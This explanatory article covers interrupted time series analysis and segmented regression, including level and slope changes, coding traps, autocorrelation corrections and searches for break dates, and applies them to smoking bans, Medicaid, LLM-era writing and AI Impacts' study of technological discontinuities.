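# Interrupted time series analysis: how to tell whether a trend has broken

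## How segmented regression measures a break in a trend

Interrupted time series analysis estimates how an event changed a quantity that was already being measured at regular intervals. The event may be a new law, a drug coming off the market or the release of a product. The analyst finds the trend in the measurements from before the event, extends it past the event's date, and compares it with the measurements that followed. The usual tool is segmented regression, which fits one straight line to the earlier measurements and another to the later ones.

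Public health researchers often use interrupted time series analysis because governments tend to change a rule for everyone at once, which leaves no unaffected group for comparison. Shadish, Cook and Campbell (2002) list applications as varied as gun control, surgery, real estate values and the effects of television. The same calculation also applies to the question of whether progress in a technology has sped up, which people are now debating about AI.

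### Why before and after is not enough

Subtracting the average measurement before an event from the average after it estimates the event's effect tolerably well when the series is otherwise flat. If the series was already rising, the difference also includes growth that would have happened without the event.

A made-up series runs 12, 14, 16, 18, 20, 22 over six periods, following the line 10 + 2t, where t counts the periods. Then an event occurs, and the next three values are 30, 33 and 36. The average rises from 17 before the event to 33 after it, a difference of 16. Without the event, the line would have continued to 24, 26 and 28, and the average would still have risen by 9. Only the remaining 7 could be an effect of the event.

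A simple before-and-after comparison can also understate an effect. Italy banned smoking in indoor public places from 10 January 2005, and Lopez Bernal, Cummins and Gasparrini (2016), in *Interrupted time series regression for the evaluation of public health interventions*, use 59 months of hospital records from Sicily to show how to evaluate the ban. Sicilian hospitals admitted 10,378 people for acute coronary events (heart attacks and similar emergencies) in 2004 and 9,802 in 2005, a fall of about 5.6%. But the admission rate had been rising before the ban. Measured against a continuation of that rise, the fall was 11% (95% confidence interval roughly 7.5% to 13.6%), about twice as large as the simple comparison shows. Adjusting for the seasons barely changed the estimate.

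That continuation is the projected trend, which represents what would have happened without the event. It can't be observed, so the method depends on the assumption that the earlier trend would have continued.

### Where the design came from

In 1963 the American psychologists Campbell and Stanley described "the time-series experiment" in their catalogue of quasi-experiments, which are studies of a treatment's effect that don't assign the treatment at random. In their first example, from chemistry, an iron bar keeps the same weight for months, then someone dips it in nitric acid and it comes out lighter. No chemist would demand a second, undipped bar as a control. Social scientists have a harder time because the things they measure also change without any treatment.

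Campbell and Stanley drew eight hypothetical series with an event in the middle. In seven of them, the value rises by the same amount from the last measurement before the event to the first one after it. The case for an effect is strong in two of those seven. In three others there is no case, in some of these because the series makes jumps of that size at other times too, with no event to explain them. Campbell and Stanley also distinguished a shift in a line's height from a change in its steepness.

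The statisticians George Box and George Tiao used more advanced mathematics. In *Comparison of Forecasts and Actuality*, they compared forecasts of monthly ozone levels in Azusa, California, with the levels that followed. Their *Intervention Analysis with Applications to Economic and Environmental Problems* (1975) extended the approach to Los Angeles smog and the consumer price index. They were mainly concerned with autocorrelation, the tendency of errors close together in time to be similar, which ordinary regression ignores.

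Most applied work today uses a simpler method. *Segmented regression analysis of interrupted time series studies in medication use research* (Wagner, Soumerai and colleagues, 2002) sets out the straight-line version for people who study prescriptions. Its example is New Hampshire's Medicaid programme, public health insurance for people on low incomes, which in September 1981 stopped paying for more than three prescriptions per patient per month. Among 860 patients who had been averaging three or more, the monthly mean dropped from about five to under three. There was no significant trend before the cap and no significant change of trend after it. Six months into the cap, patients were receiving 2.8 prescriptions, compared with the 5.2 projected from the earlier data, a cut of 46%. Because the series was flat on either side of the drop, comparing simple averages would have given nearly the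 same result. The regression is more useful for series with an underlying trend, such as Sicily's.

### The equation, term by term

The standard model is

y = b0 + b1·t + b2·D + b3·(t − T)·D + error

Here y is the measured quantity and t counts periods from the start of the series. T is the breakpoint, where the trend is allowed to change. In this form of the equation, it is the first period after the event. D equals 0 before T and 1 from T onwards. This form goes back to the statisticians Huitema and McKean, and *Comparison of six statistical methods for interrupted time series studies* applies it to 190 published series.

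Before the breakpoint, D is 0, so the third and fourth terms are zero and the model is a straight line with height b0 at time zero and slope b1. The projected trend is the continuation of that line past T.

At the breakpoint, D switches to 1 but t − T is still 0, so the new line differs from the old one by b2, the level change. Each further period adds b3, the slope change, to this difference, so the later line has a slope of b1 + b3. The error term is the part of each observation that the lines don't account for. Ordinary least squares, the usual fitting procedure, picks the four coefficients that minimize the sum of the squared errors.

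In the made-up series, T is 7:

| t | Observed | Projected trend | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 30 | 24 | 6 |
| 8 | 33 | 26 | 7 |
| 9 | 36 | 28 | 8 |

The level change is 6 and the slope change is 1. The effect at any later date is b2 + b3·(t − T), which at t = 9 gives 6 + 1 × 2 = 8. Because the slope changed, the size of the effect depends on the date, and here it keeps growing for as long as both lines are extended.

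A study may not need both terms. Leaving out b3 restricts the model to a jump in level, while leaving out b2 restricts it to a change in slope. Lopez Bernal and colleagues advise researchers to choose which terms to include before looking at the outcome, based on what they already know about how the event works. A researcher who tries several shapes and keeps the best fit is more likely to mistake random variation for an effect. For the smoking ban, Lopez Bernal and colleagues assumed an immediate jump with no change in slope, because earlier evidence suggested that the acute risk to the heart from smoke fades soon after exposure ends. Lung cancer would have been a poor outcome for the same design because the delay between smoke exposure and disease is long and varies widely.

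### A trap in the coding

Many papers write the last term as t·D instead of (t − T)·D. Both forms give the same two fitted lines and the same errors, but the coefficient on D means something different in each.

With t·D in the made-up series, that coefficient is −1. A reader who takes it for the level change will conclude that the event pushed the series down slightly, when the series actually jumped by 6. The coefficient measures the gap between the two lines at t = 0, seven periods before the event, where the later line doesn't describe the data. At that point the later line, 9 + 3t, has a height of 9, and the earlier line has a height of 10. Adding the slope change times T to the coefficient gives the level change: −1 + 1 × 7 = 6.

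*Interpretation of coefficients in segmented regression for interrupted time series analyses* (Wang, Nonzee and colleagues, 2025) works through the algebra and then fits both versions to the Sicilian data, this time with a slope term. With t·D, the coefficient on D is −0.29 admissions per 1,000 people (standard error 0.22, p = 0.18), which by the usual conventions counts as no clear effect. The actual level change is −0.25 (standard error 0.08, p = 0.002), which counts as strong evidence. The two estimates are close only because the slope hardly changed in Sicily. The first has a standard error nearly three times as large because it describes a line extended back three years beyond its own data.

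Even the tutorial by Lopez Bernal and colleagues makes this mistake, writing the term as t·D and then describing the coefficient on D as the level change. Their 11% estimate is unaffected because the model that produced it left out the slope term. *Conducting interrupted time-series analysis for single- and multiple-group comparisons* (Linden, 2015), which documents a command for the statistics package Stata, also shows the plain product in its equation. But its data table uses a counter that starts at 0 in the first period after the event, so the coefficient on D is the level change.

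Wagner and colleagues use a third convention, starting their counter at 1 in the first month of the policy. In the made-up series, this gives a coefficient of 5 on D, and the slope term adds the remaining 1 in that first month. These conventions are all valid, but readers can't interpret a published coefficient without knowing the counter's value in the first period after the event.

### Free and joined fits

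The equation above gives a free fit, in which the later line can start at any height. In a joined fit, the two lines must meet at the breakpoint, so the trend can bend but cannot jump. People often draw joined fits because a single line with a kink looks natural, but the result can be badly misleading if the series really did jump.

Suppose the later values had been 30, 32 and 34. The series would then shift up by 6 and keep growing by 2 per period, as before. A free fit would recover a level change of 6 and a slope change of 0.

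Now fit a joined line to the same numbers. Keep the old line as it was and hinge the new one to it at t = 6, where the old line has reached 22. The three later points lie 8, 10 and 12 above the hinge, at distances of one, two and three periods. The least-squares slope through the hinge is

(1×8 + 2×10 + 3×12) / (1² + 2² + 3²) = 64/14 ≈ 4.6

The joined fit makes a jump look like an acceleration. Growth appears to rise from 2 per period to 4.6, although the series' growth rate never changed. Re-estimating both lines together, still joined at t = 6, reduces the error but does not remove it, giving slopes of 2.3 before and 4.1 after.

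The difference matters most for forecasting. At t = 12 the true series will be at 40, but the hinged line with slope 4.6 predicts more than 49, and the overshoot grows with every further period. The line overshoots because it treats a one-time jump of 6, equal to three periods of the old growth, as an acceleration, which would add to the gain in every period it lasted.

The problem is visible in the errors. The joined line passes through about 26.6, 31.1 and 35.7, so it is well below the first point and above the last. This pattern is obvious with three noiseless points, but among a dozen noisy ones it can look like scatter, so it is safer to run the free fit first and check whether the level change is close to zero.

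A joined fit, which allows the trend to bend but not jump, is sensible when a policy arrives gradually, district by district, because there may be no reason to expect a jump. It also has one fewer number to estimate than the free fit, which helps when only a handful of measurements follow the event. With so few measurements, the free fit can miss a small real acceleration because its estimates of the jump and the change in slope are both uncertain.

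### Where the date comes from

So far T has come from outside the data. Italy's parliament, for example, did not use Sicilian admission figures to choose the date. Hamaker and Mulder (2026), in *Interrupted time series model*, call it critical that the timing of the event is known. Campbell and Stanley had already argued that the researcher must name the event before examining the series, which rules out finding the most dramatic shift first and then looking for something that preceded it.

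Analysts can instead estimate the breakpoint from the data by trying every possible breakpoint and keeping the one that gives the best fit. This is a legitimate way to estimate when a trend changed, if it changed at all, but it doesn't test whether a particular event changed it. The usual significance tests also don't apply, because even pure noise has a best-fitting breakpoint.

Even when the date of a change is known, its effect may be delayed. When Medicaid stopped paying for 141 drugs it considered ineffective, patients took two to three months to settle on substitutes. Wagner and colleagues suggest dropping such transition months from the analysis or treating them as a separate segment. Campbell and Stanley thought a delayed effect could be almost as convincing as an immediate one if the researcher had predicted the delay.

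Hubarava and Ineichen (2026) used segmented regression to study scientific writing in *Accelerated Drift of Scientific Prose in the LLM Era*. They collected 638,937 preprint records dated up to April 2026, covering artificial intelligence, statistics, quantitative biology and medicine. They fixed the breakpoint at November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and fitted a level change and a slope change to monthly averages of dozens of features of the abstracts.

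Many of the slopes changed after the breakpoint. The Flesch-Kincaid score converts the length of words and sentences into an American school grade. In AI abstracts, it rose 0.54 grades per year faster after the breakpoint than before, and in medical abstracts 0.17 grades per year faster. Longer words account for most of the faster rise in all four fields. Use of the word "across" also grew faster in all four.

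Use of "delve", which had become notorious as a sign of machine-written text, instead rose sharply and then fell back. Its estimated slope changes are slightly negative and not statistically significant because the model fits a single straight line through both the rise and the fall. For such cases, Hubarava and Ineichen also averaged the gap between the observed values and the projected trend over 2023 and 2024, which detects a temporary departure that the slope change misses.

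Hubarava and Ineichen then moved the breakpoint to earlier dates as a check. Tests at these false dates often detected existing drift, but November 2022 gave the largest slope change in 19 of 20 comparisons. Even so, they do not claim that ChatGPT caused the shift. Scientists adopted the new tools gradually and unevenly, and machine translation or changing editorial habits could have shifted the same trends in the same direction.

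## Why an apparent break can be false

Segmented regression gives a level change and a slope change for any series cut in two. Whether those numbers describe an effect of the event depends on assumptions listed in *Multilevel non-linear interrupted time series analysis* (Waken, Wang and colleagues, 2025). The analyst must know the exact date of the event, the event must stay in force, and nobody must react to it in advance. The make-up of the group must not change in a way that affects the outcome. The projected trend must have the right shape, and nothing else must disturb the series afterwards. Ordinary standard errors also require the errors to be independent.

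### Errors that come in streaks

A hospital with an unusually bad month for infections will often have another bad month after it, because some of the infected patients are still there. Its errors are autocorrelated. In the simplest version, first-order autocorrelation, each error depends directly on the one just before it:

e(t) = ρ·e(t − 1) + w(t)

Here w(t) is random noise drawn anew each month, and ρ, which lies between −1 and 1, is the correlation between consecutive errors. If ρ is 0.5, half of this month's error carries over into next month and a quarter into the month after.

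Ordinary least squares treats every month as new evidence, although part of each month's error is left over from the month before. For the mean of a long series, the true variance exceeds the variance under independence by a factor of

1 + 2(ρ + ρ² + ρ³ + …) = (1 + ρ)/(1 − ρ)

If monthly errors follow a first-order autoregressive process with ρ = 0.5, the variance of the mean is about 3 times what it would be with independent errors, so 48 monthly values estimate the mean about as precisely as 16 independent ones. The true standard error is about 1.7 times the one calculated by assuming independence, and an interval labelled 95% contains the true mean only about 74% of the time. Autocorrelation doesn't bias the estimate, since a streak of errors is as likely to be low as high. But a streak of high errors just after the breakpoint looks like a jump, and ordinary least squares can give it a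 very small p-value.

Statisticians correct for autocorrelation in several ways. The Newey-West method keeps the fitted lines but recalculates their standard errors to account for correlations between nearby errors. The Prais-Winsten method estimates ρ from a first fit, subtracts ρ times each observation from the next one so that the remaining errors are roughly independent, and fits the lines again. Restricted maximum likelihood (REML) estimates ρ while allowing for the variation that the fitted lines have already absorbed. ARIMA (autoregressive integrated moving average) models include the dependence on earlier values or errors and estimate it together with the lines.

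Turner, Forbes and colleagues' *Evaluation of statistical methods used in the analysis of interrupted time series* tested these methods on simulated data with known level and slope changes. It covered 800 scenarios, with 10,000 series in each and between 6 and 100 points per series. Every method estimated the level and slope changes correctly on average, but every method underestimated the autocorrelation, ρ. In series of fewer than 24 points, the estimates of ρ were often negative. The underestimation occurs because the fitted lines partly follow streaks of high or low values, which leaves less autocorrelation in the residuals.

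As a result, the confidence intervals were generally too narrow. With ordinary least squares and autocorrelated errors, the intervals shrank as the series got longer but contained the true value less often. Only REML with the Satterthwaite small-sample adjustment produced intervals that contained the true value 95% of the time, as intended, and only in moderate to long series. Those intervals were sometimes so wide that the method missed real effects. Turner and colleagues recommend REML for most series but ordinary least squares for those with fewer than 12 points, where the corrections do more harm than good.

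Many researchers correct for autocorrelation only if the Durbin-Watson test detects it. In simulations with 48 points and a true autocorrelation (ρ) of 0.2, the test detected it 7% of the time, wrongly indicated none 63% of the time and was inconclusive in the rest. With 24 points, it detected even a ρ of 0.8 only 26% of the time. A negative result from a short series is therefore almost no evidence that autocorrelation is absent.

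The choice of correction can change a study's conclusion. One hospital started cleaning rooms with dilute bleach to reduce infections with the gut bacterium *C. difficile*. Researchers had 10 monthly infection rates from before the change and 24 from after it, and the p-value for the immediate drop ranged from 0.002 to 0.095 depending on the method. When the same team reanalysed 190 published series in *Comparison of six statistical methods for interrupted time series studies*, pairs of methods disagreed about statistical significance in 4 to 25% of cases. For level changes, Newey-West gave a significant result where adjusted REML did not in 20% of the series, and the reverse happened in 1%. The team advises researchers to name their method in advance and not to rely on the significance threshold.

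### A second event at the same time

Suppose a city bans smoking in bars in the same month that its hospitals tighten their rules for admitting patients, and admissions drop by 12 a week. The regression has one indicator variable, D, which changes from 0 to 1 at that date, so its coefficient combines the effects of the ban and the new rules. Ten more years of data would narrow the confidence interval around the combined effect but would not separate the two. A longer series does help with autocorrelation, provided the analyst uses a suitable method.

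When a smoking ban and new hospital rules take effect together, separating their effects requires information from outside the series. Suppose admissions fell by 12 in the city with both changes and by 5 in a neighbouring city that adopted only the hospital rules. Using the neighbour as a comparison series, the analyst can subtract 5 from 12 and attribute the other 7 to the ban. This works if the hospital rules had the same effect in both cities and the ban had no effect next door. Either condition may not hold. For example, smokers might cross the city boundary to drink, which would change admissions in the neighbouring city too.

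Some studies compare groups that the event affected equally. *Navigating the Changing Landscape of Online Knowledge Consumption and Production* (Kim, Vitale and colleagues, 2026) studied Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, over the year before and the year after ChatGPT's release. It sorted users by what they had posted in the first year. Users with at least ten posts were "consumers" if at least 80% of those posts were questions, and "producers" if at least 80% were answers. A single regression covered all the groups, with consumers as the reference, so each coefficient for producers measures how they differed from consumers.

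For weekly answers per user, the consumers' level change was +0.175 and the producers' coefficient was −0.391. The producers' own level change is the sum of the two, −0.216, so reading −0.391 as their decline would overstate it by about 80%.

The comparison rules out some explanations, since a holiday or site outage that moved both averages by the same amount could not have produced the gap of 0.391. But both groups could use ChatGPT, so the subtraction also removes any effect it had on both, and the gap doesn't estimate ChatGPT's effect on either group. The subtraction also doesn't remove the effect of a coincident event that affected the groups differently. Stack Overflow banned AI-generated content on 5 December 2022, five days after ChatGPT came out, and the two events are hard to separate in weekly data. Kim and colleagues suggest that experienced answerers may have been more likely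 to obey the ban. They describe their results as changes associated with ChatGPT's release and don't claim to have measured the effect of using it.

### Changes in who and what is counted

The rise in consumers' answers looks as if ChatGPT had turned people who ask questions into people who answer them. Kim and colleagues checked by splitting the consumers who had ever answered during the two years into three sets:

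| Consumers who answered | Number of users | Average answers before | Average answers after |
|---|---|---|---|
| In both years | 2,802 | 2.77 | 2.75 |
| Only before the release | 4,506 | 1.83 | – |
| Only after the release | 611 | – | 2.36 |

The average number of answers per answering consumer rose from 2.2 to 2.7, largely because the people who answered least had stopped. Those who kept answering did so at the same rate as before. Consumers' total answers, calculated by multiplying the figures in the table, fell from about 16,000 to about 9,100.

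Some of the loss of active users after the release would have happened anyway, because users counted as consumers only if they had been active in the year before it. The group could lose active members but not recruit new ones, so it would have shrunk after any date. Sorting users by their activity in an earlier year and testing for a break at a false release date would show how much of the change comes from the sorting.

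A change in how something is measured can also cause a break. Waken and colleagues estimate that prostate cancer diagnoses roughly doubled among men aged 45 to 54 when a new blood test, the PSA test, came into use. The test finds cancers that doctors would otherwise have found later or never, so the break shows a real effect on diagnoses but would be badly wrong as evidence about how many men had cancer. The usual remedy is to run the old and new measures side by side for a while and convert one into the other, but that is only possible if somebody kept using the old measure.

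People can distort the series by acting before an expected event. Patients who hear about a future cap on prescriptions may fill extra ones in the month before it starts. That raises the end of the earlier line and lowers the start of the later one, so the drop looks bigger than it is. An analyst can leave out the months between the announcement and the event, though rumours may have started before the announcement.

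### A test against a real experiment

In 2008 Oregon had room for only some of the low-income adults who wanted Medicaid coverage, so the state drew names by lottery. Because chance decided who could apply, researchers can measure the effect of coverage by comparing people whose names were drawn with those whose names were not. *Testing the Validity of the Single Interrupted Time Series Design* (Baicker and Svoronos, 2019) shows that an interrupted time series without this comparison would have produced large, statistically significant estimates in the wrong direction.

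Statistical significance could not reveal the error here because a standard error measures the scatter around the fitted lines, not how far the projected trend is from what would have happened without the intervention. For instance, people often seek help when their needs are unusually high, and those needs may then fall whether or not they get it. One experiment can't show how often the design fails, and Oregon may be a harder case than a long, stable series with an abrupt change of policy. But the experiment is good evidence that an estimate from a single series can have the wrong sign even when its p-value is tiny.

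### Dates chosen for their fit

The usual significance test assumes that the date of the break was chosen in advance. If the analyst instead searched for the best-fitting date, the test is far too easy to pass. A test at the 5% level has a 5% chance of finding a break at a given date in a series that has none. With 20 independent tests, the chance of at least one false break would be 64%. Tests at neighbouring dates share most of their data, so the real chance is lower, but still well above 5%.

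In *Tests for Parameter Instability and Structural Change With Unknown Change Point*, Andrews (1993) worked out how to correct for searching across many dates for a break. The largest test statistic across all candidate dates has its own probability distribution, so it must exceed a higher threshold, or critical value, to count as significant. For a break in one coefficient, the 1% critical value is 12.16 (Hansen, 2012, *Structural Breaks*, lecture slides), compared with 6.63 for a date fixed in advance.

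These thresholds hold for large samples and for explanatory variables that are stationary, meaning their statistical behaviour stays the same over time. Calendar time always increases, so a regression on a time trend violates the second condition. Vogelsang (1997), in *Wald-Type Tests for Detecting Breaks in the Trend Function*, extended the tests to series with trends. O'Reilly and Whelan (2005), in *Testing Parameter Stability*, report that Andrews's thresholds also perform poorly when the explanatory variables are highly persistent or the size of the errors varies.

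Hansen's example is a regression for forecasting American GDP, using quarterly data from 1960 to 2011. The largest test statistic was 27, just over the 1% threshold of 26.72, which gives a p-value of 0.008. He then ran the same search on many artificial series with no break. Based on these simulations, the p-value was 0.106, which most researchers would not count as evidence of a break. Hansen's version of this method is limited because it assumes errors without autocorrelation. The break date was also uncertain. The best fit put it at the end of 1980, but one method gave a 90% interval from 1979 to 1982, while another gave an interval from 1981 to 2011.

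Other analysts compare models by the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), where a lower score is better. BIC measures how badly a model fits and adds a penalty for each number the model estimates. The penalty per number is the natural logarithm of the number of observations, which is about 3.9 for 48 observations. A model that lets the line jump and change slope at a date chosen by search estimates three more numbers than a single line does: the jump, the change in slope and the date. Analysts who forget to count the date make a break look better supported than it is.

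Counting the break date as one estimated number may still penalize it too little. In *Akaike information criterion for segmented regression models*, Nakajima and Ninomiya (2025) point out that the usual BIC-type criteria penalize a breakpoint equally whether or not the line jumps there. They worked out the correct penalty for a related criterion, AIC, which normally adds 2 for each estimated number. A break date found by searching the data should add 6 if the line can jump there, but only 2 if the two lines must meet. Applying this to Britain's COVID-19 infections, they concluded that some of the jumps in an earlier analysis may not exist.

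BIC in its ordinary form also assumes that the errors are independent, so it can select a false breakpoint when a long run of errors falls on the same side of the trend. It also ranks only the models that the analyst includes.

### Curves that look like breaks

Suppose the true series is t², which curves smoothly and has no break. Its first eight values are 1, 4, 9, 16, 25, 36, 49 and 64. Fitting separate lines before and after a breakpoint at t = 5 gives 5t − 5 for the first four values and 13t − 41 for the last four. The slope appears to jump from 5 to 13, and the later line starts 4 above the projection of the earlier one.

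The squared errors add up to 168 for a single straight line and 8 for the two lines, so BIC strongly favors the break, even with the penalty for the date. But the estimated slope change in this series is 8 at every breakpoint that leaves at least two points on each side. Moving the breakpoint to false dates, as Hubarava and Ineichen did in their study of scientific prose, is therefore a useful check, because a steady curve produces an acceleration at all of them. The errors on each side of the breakpoint also run +1, −1, −1, +1, which is what happens when a straight line is fitted to a curve.

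The obvious remedy is to fit a curve as well as the two lines and compare the fits. If a quantity grows by a constant percentage, its logarithm follows a straight line, so an apparent acceleration on the original scale disappears. Waken and colleagues go further by letting the underlying trend change from one period to the next and describing the effect with a flexible curve. In simulations with no effect, their model detected an overall effect only 2.3% of the time. But a flexible trend may also absorb part of a real break. With few, noisy data points, a gentle curve and a small kink can fit about equally well, so the data can't show which is right.

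### Breaks near the end of a series

People usually care most about the most recent break, which has the fewest measurements after it. The uncertainty of a slope falls quickly as points accumulate. If the errors are independent and have equal variance, a slope estimated from three consecutive points has a standard error about 8.5 times as large as one estimated from twelve.

With three points, the fitted slope is half the difference between the last value and the first, and the middle value has no effect on it. In the made-up series from the previous section, the values after the event were 30, 33 and 36, which gave a slope of 3, compared with 2 before. If the last value had been 34, the slope would have stayed at 2, so the apparent acceleration depends on a single measurement.

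Searching for the break date doesn't help when the apparent break is near the end of the series. Hansen recommends excluding the first and last 15% of a series from the search, because estimates from so few points are misleading. In a 48-month series, that excludes roughly the last seven months. The search tests also have little power to detect a break near the end, so failing to find one there is only weak evidence that the trend hasn't broken.

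Hansen describes a test by Andrews for cases where only a few periods follow the suspected break. It compares the errors in those periods with the errors in every earlier stretch of the same length, and counts how often an earlier stretch looked at least as unusual. A series with only a dozen points before the suspected break has very few stretches to compare, so the practical remedy is to wait for more measurements.

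## How AI Impacts counted discontinuities in technology

A series with only a few recent points often can't show whether its trend has broken, so it helps to know how often technologies jump ahead of their trends. Between 2015 and 2020, AI Impacts, a research group that studies how AI may develop, collected historical cases to find out. Its *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015) explains that people disagreed about whether AI would reach human-level ability through an abrupt jump. The frequency of jumps in other technologies could serve as a baseline, to be raised or lowered based on evidence about AI itself. AI Impacts thought the question mattered because an abrupt jump would be more likely to surprise people and cause large shifts in power.

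### Measuring a jump in years

AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* describes how the researchers chose a metric, such as the amount of cotton ginned per person per day, and collected its record values over time. At each new record they judged what the trend had been, treating it as linear or exponential unless it was very clearly something else. They took the past rate of progress to be the average between an earlier record and the latest one, without fitting a line. They then divided the new advance by that rate to get the number of years it would have taken at the old pace, and subtracted the years that had actually passed.

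In AI Impacts' example, a metric stands at 600 units and has been growing by 2 units a year. Five years later, a new development raises it to 800. At the earlier rate, that gain of 200 units would have taken 100 years. It took 5, so the development arrived 95 years early.

The same number comes out of the level change. Had the trend continued, the metric would have reached 610 after five years, so the new value is 190 above the projected trend. Dividing 190 by the old slope of 2 gives 95. In general,

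years ahead = (new value − projected value) / old slope

For an exponential trend, the same formula applies to the logarithms of the values.

AI Impacts called an advance a discontinuity if it arrived at least ten years earlier than projected from past progress, and a large discontinuity if it arrived at least a hundred years earlier. The projection starts from the last record, so if a metric doesn't improve for a century and then makes up all the missed progress at once, the jump doesn't count as a discontinuity.

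### Jumps and changes of pace

One example is superconductors, which carry electricity without resistance when they are cold enough. From 1911 to 1986, the highest temperature at which any known material superconducted rose by an average of 0.41 kelvin a year, to 35 K. In 1987 a new ceramic superconducted at 93 K. At the earlier rate, that gain of 58 K would have taken about 141 years. It took one year, so AI Impacts' *Historic trends in the maximum superconducting temperature* lists it as a 140-year discontinuity.

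Afterwards the record rose by 5.7 K a year, about fourteen times as fast as before. The 140-year figure doesn't include this change in slope, and would have been the same if progress had stopped at 93 K. AI Impacts noted such changes separately. The measure can miss even very large ones. Around the time jet-propelled cars arrived, progress in the land speed record went from 1.8 to 164 miles per hour per year, yet no record was ten years ahead of linear progress across the whole series, because the records came so close together that each was only a modest step beyond the last.

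The researchers also had to decide when to start using a faster trend as the baseline. They generally did so at the third point, after two discontinuities in a row, because a single jump might not be repeated. But even one jump raises the average used for the next record. Later in 1987 another material reached 105 K, 12 K above the 93 K record, and AI Impacts counted this as a 10-year discontinuity. That matches the average since 1911 with the 93 K record included, about 1.2 K a year. At the earlier average of 0.41 K a year, the same increase would have counted as 29 years.

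Changes in the rate of progress often coincided with discontinuities. Grace (2020), the project's lead author, counted 15 trends with a fairly sharp change in their rate of progress, and in 14 of them at least one such change coincided with a discontinuity. She called this a quick observation that needed checking. If it holds, a discontinuity is some evidence that faster progress will follow, though its size doesn't indicate how much faster.

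### What "robust" means

An advance can be many years ahead of a trend without being surprising if the earlier points are so few or scattered that almost any next value would be plausible. AI Impacts therefore called a discontinuity "robust" only if a researcher judged that it clearly departed from an established trend.

Statisticians would normally use a prediction interval, the range that should contain the next observation with a stated probability if the trend continues. For a straight line, the 95% interval extends on either side of the projected value by

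m · s · √(1 + 1/n + d²/S)

Here s is the residual standard deviation, meaning the typical scatter around the line, and n is the number of earlier points. The distance in time from their average date to the new point is d, and S is the sum of their own squared distances from that date. The multiplier m depends on n and is 2.78 for six points. With six evenly spaced points, a residual standard deviation of 1 and the next point one period later, the result is

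2.78 × 1 × √(1 + 0.17 + 0.70) ≈ 3.8

A jump of 6, as in the made-up series, would stand out against that much scatter. A jump of 3 would not.

The figure in years doesn't reflect this distinction. Suppose the same scatter surrounds a trend that rises by only 0.1 a year. A jump of 3 would then count as a 30-year discontinuity, although it would still be inside the interval. The slope has a standard error of about 0.24, so it is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and dividing the jump by it gives a figure that means very little.

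A prediction interval has the advantage that anyone can recalculate it. However, it assumes independent errors around a line of the right shape, and a series of records breaks that assumption because a record can never go down. A researcher can also allow for gaps in the data, which the formula can't do. For example, two cotton gins, from 1747 and 1788, each appear to be more than a thousand years ahead of the trend, but AI Impacts suspected that it didn't know about earlier machines.

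In *A prior for technological discontinuities*, the forecaster Nuño Sempere argues that the "robust" label is too strict because it excludes jumps that probably happened but left poor or ambiguous data. One example is the fall in book prices after printing reached Europe.

### What the count found

AI Impacts examined 38 trends in 21 areas of technology. Twenty of the trends had at least one discontinuity of ten years or more, and 15 had at least one of a hundred years or more. There were 88 discontinuities in all, but the researchers judged only 20 of them robust. Fourteen of those were also large, and ten events produced all fourteen:

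- the Pyramid of Djoser
- the steamship *Great Eastern*
- the first working transatlantic telegraph cable
- the second cable, eight years later
- the Paris Gun, a German long-range gun of the First World War
- the first non-stop flight across the Atlantic
- the George Washington Bridge
- nuclear weapons
- the first intercontinental ballistic missile
- the 93 K superconductor

Neither of the two AI trends in the collection had a discontinuity of ten years. AlexNet, a neural network, mislabelled 16.4% of the images in the 2012 ImageNet competition, while every other team that year and in the previous two years mislabelled at least a quarter. AI Impacts' *Effect of AlexNet on historic trends in image recognition* puts it 3 years ahead of the trend in the error rate, 4 years ahead using the logarithm of the error rate and 6 years ahead using its reciprocal. The trend was based on only two earlier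 competitions, which weren't enough to show which of these scales was right.

According to AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI*, the rating of the best chess program on a Swedish list rose steadily from 1984 to 2018, apart from a jump in 2008 equal to four years of progress at the usual rate. That year the testers moved some programs to a faster computer, and a much stronger program took first place at about the same time. The average program gained 120 points. Rating lists that hadn't changed their hardware also showed a jump, but it was about 120 points smaller, so the new computer and the new program both seem to have contributed.

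### Why these are not ordinary rates

AI Impacts found at least one large robust discontinuity in 32% of the trends. This share can't be generalized to all technologies, because AI Impacts started from about ninety suggestions of things that might have been discontinuous, some of them submitted in response to a bounty, and investigated those that looked promising and had usable data. It describes its results as a loose upper bound on how often jumps occur in similar trends. However, it examined some trends for only part of their history and may have missed jumps outside that period, which would make the share too low.

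Sempere tried to avoid the selection by taking 50 technologies from a Wikipedia history of technology. After reading briefly about each, he judged that 19 had a discontinuity, 13 might have had one and 18 probably hadn't. He called 12 of them, or 24%, "big", and guessed that a closer investigation would confirm a third of those as large and robust, which would leave 4 in 50, or 8%. An AI Impacts researcher replied that the group had already studied eight of the 50. Sempere had rated seven of those eight as plausible big discontinuities, while AI Impacts had found discontinuities in three. Sempere's sample is less selected, but he probably counted too many discontinuities because he judged each technology quickly.

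The choice of metric also affects how many discontinuities appear. Sixteen of the 38 trends measured features of products, such as ship size or building height, and these had 73 of the 88 discontinuities. The six trends that came closer to measuring what a product was for, such as cotton ginned per person per day, had only two discontinuities. Nuclear weapons were about 7,000 years ahead of the trend in energy released per weight of explosive, but they were not clearly an advance in energy per dollar. A benchmark that measures one narrow skill may therefore jump more readily than a measure of how useful AI is overall, although six trends are little evidence for this.

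The same baseline can also sound high or low depending on how one expresses it. Large robust discontinuities occurred in 32% of trends, but they made up only 1.4% of new data points, and a trend had on average 0.001 of them per year. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) acknowledges that AI might gain abilities suddenly when it crosses some threshold, such as a level of coherence in reasoning. It expects the effect to be small because other fields have thresholds too, and discontinuous progress is still rare in them. "Rare" is a fair description of any given year, but the record is less reassuring over the whole history of a technology, for which even Sempere's lower estimate is about one in twelve.

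Some people reject the baseline. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long argued that AI could become powerful abruptly, doesn't think bridge lengths are relevant to the question. In *Shulman and Yudkowsky on AI progress*, the researcher Carl Shulman defends the AI Impacts data and notes that nuclear weapons are an extreme case within it. The comparison can be useful even if bridges and AI work differently, because the data show how often people trying to improve something find one innovation that puts them far ahead. But that is only a starting point, and good evidence about how AI improves should outweigh it.

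### The shape of the curve

The Royal Navy's largest ships grew at an increasing rate from the 1630s to the 1870s. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in ship size* treats the growth as linear until about 1800 and exponential afterwards. Measured against that trend, tonnage (a measure of cargo capacity) had eleven discontinuities of ten years or more, and displacement (the ship's weight) had six. The largest came from HMS *Warrior*, an iron-hulled warship of 1860, whose tonnage was 77 years ahead of the trend.

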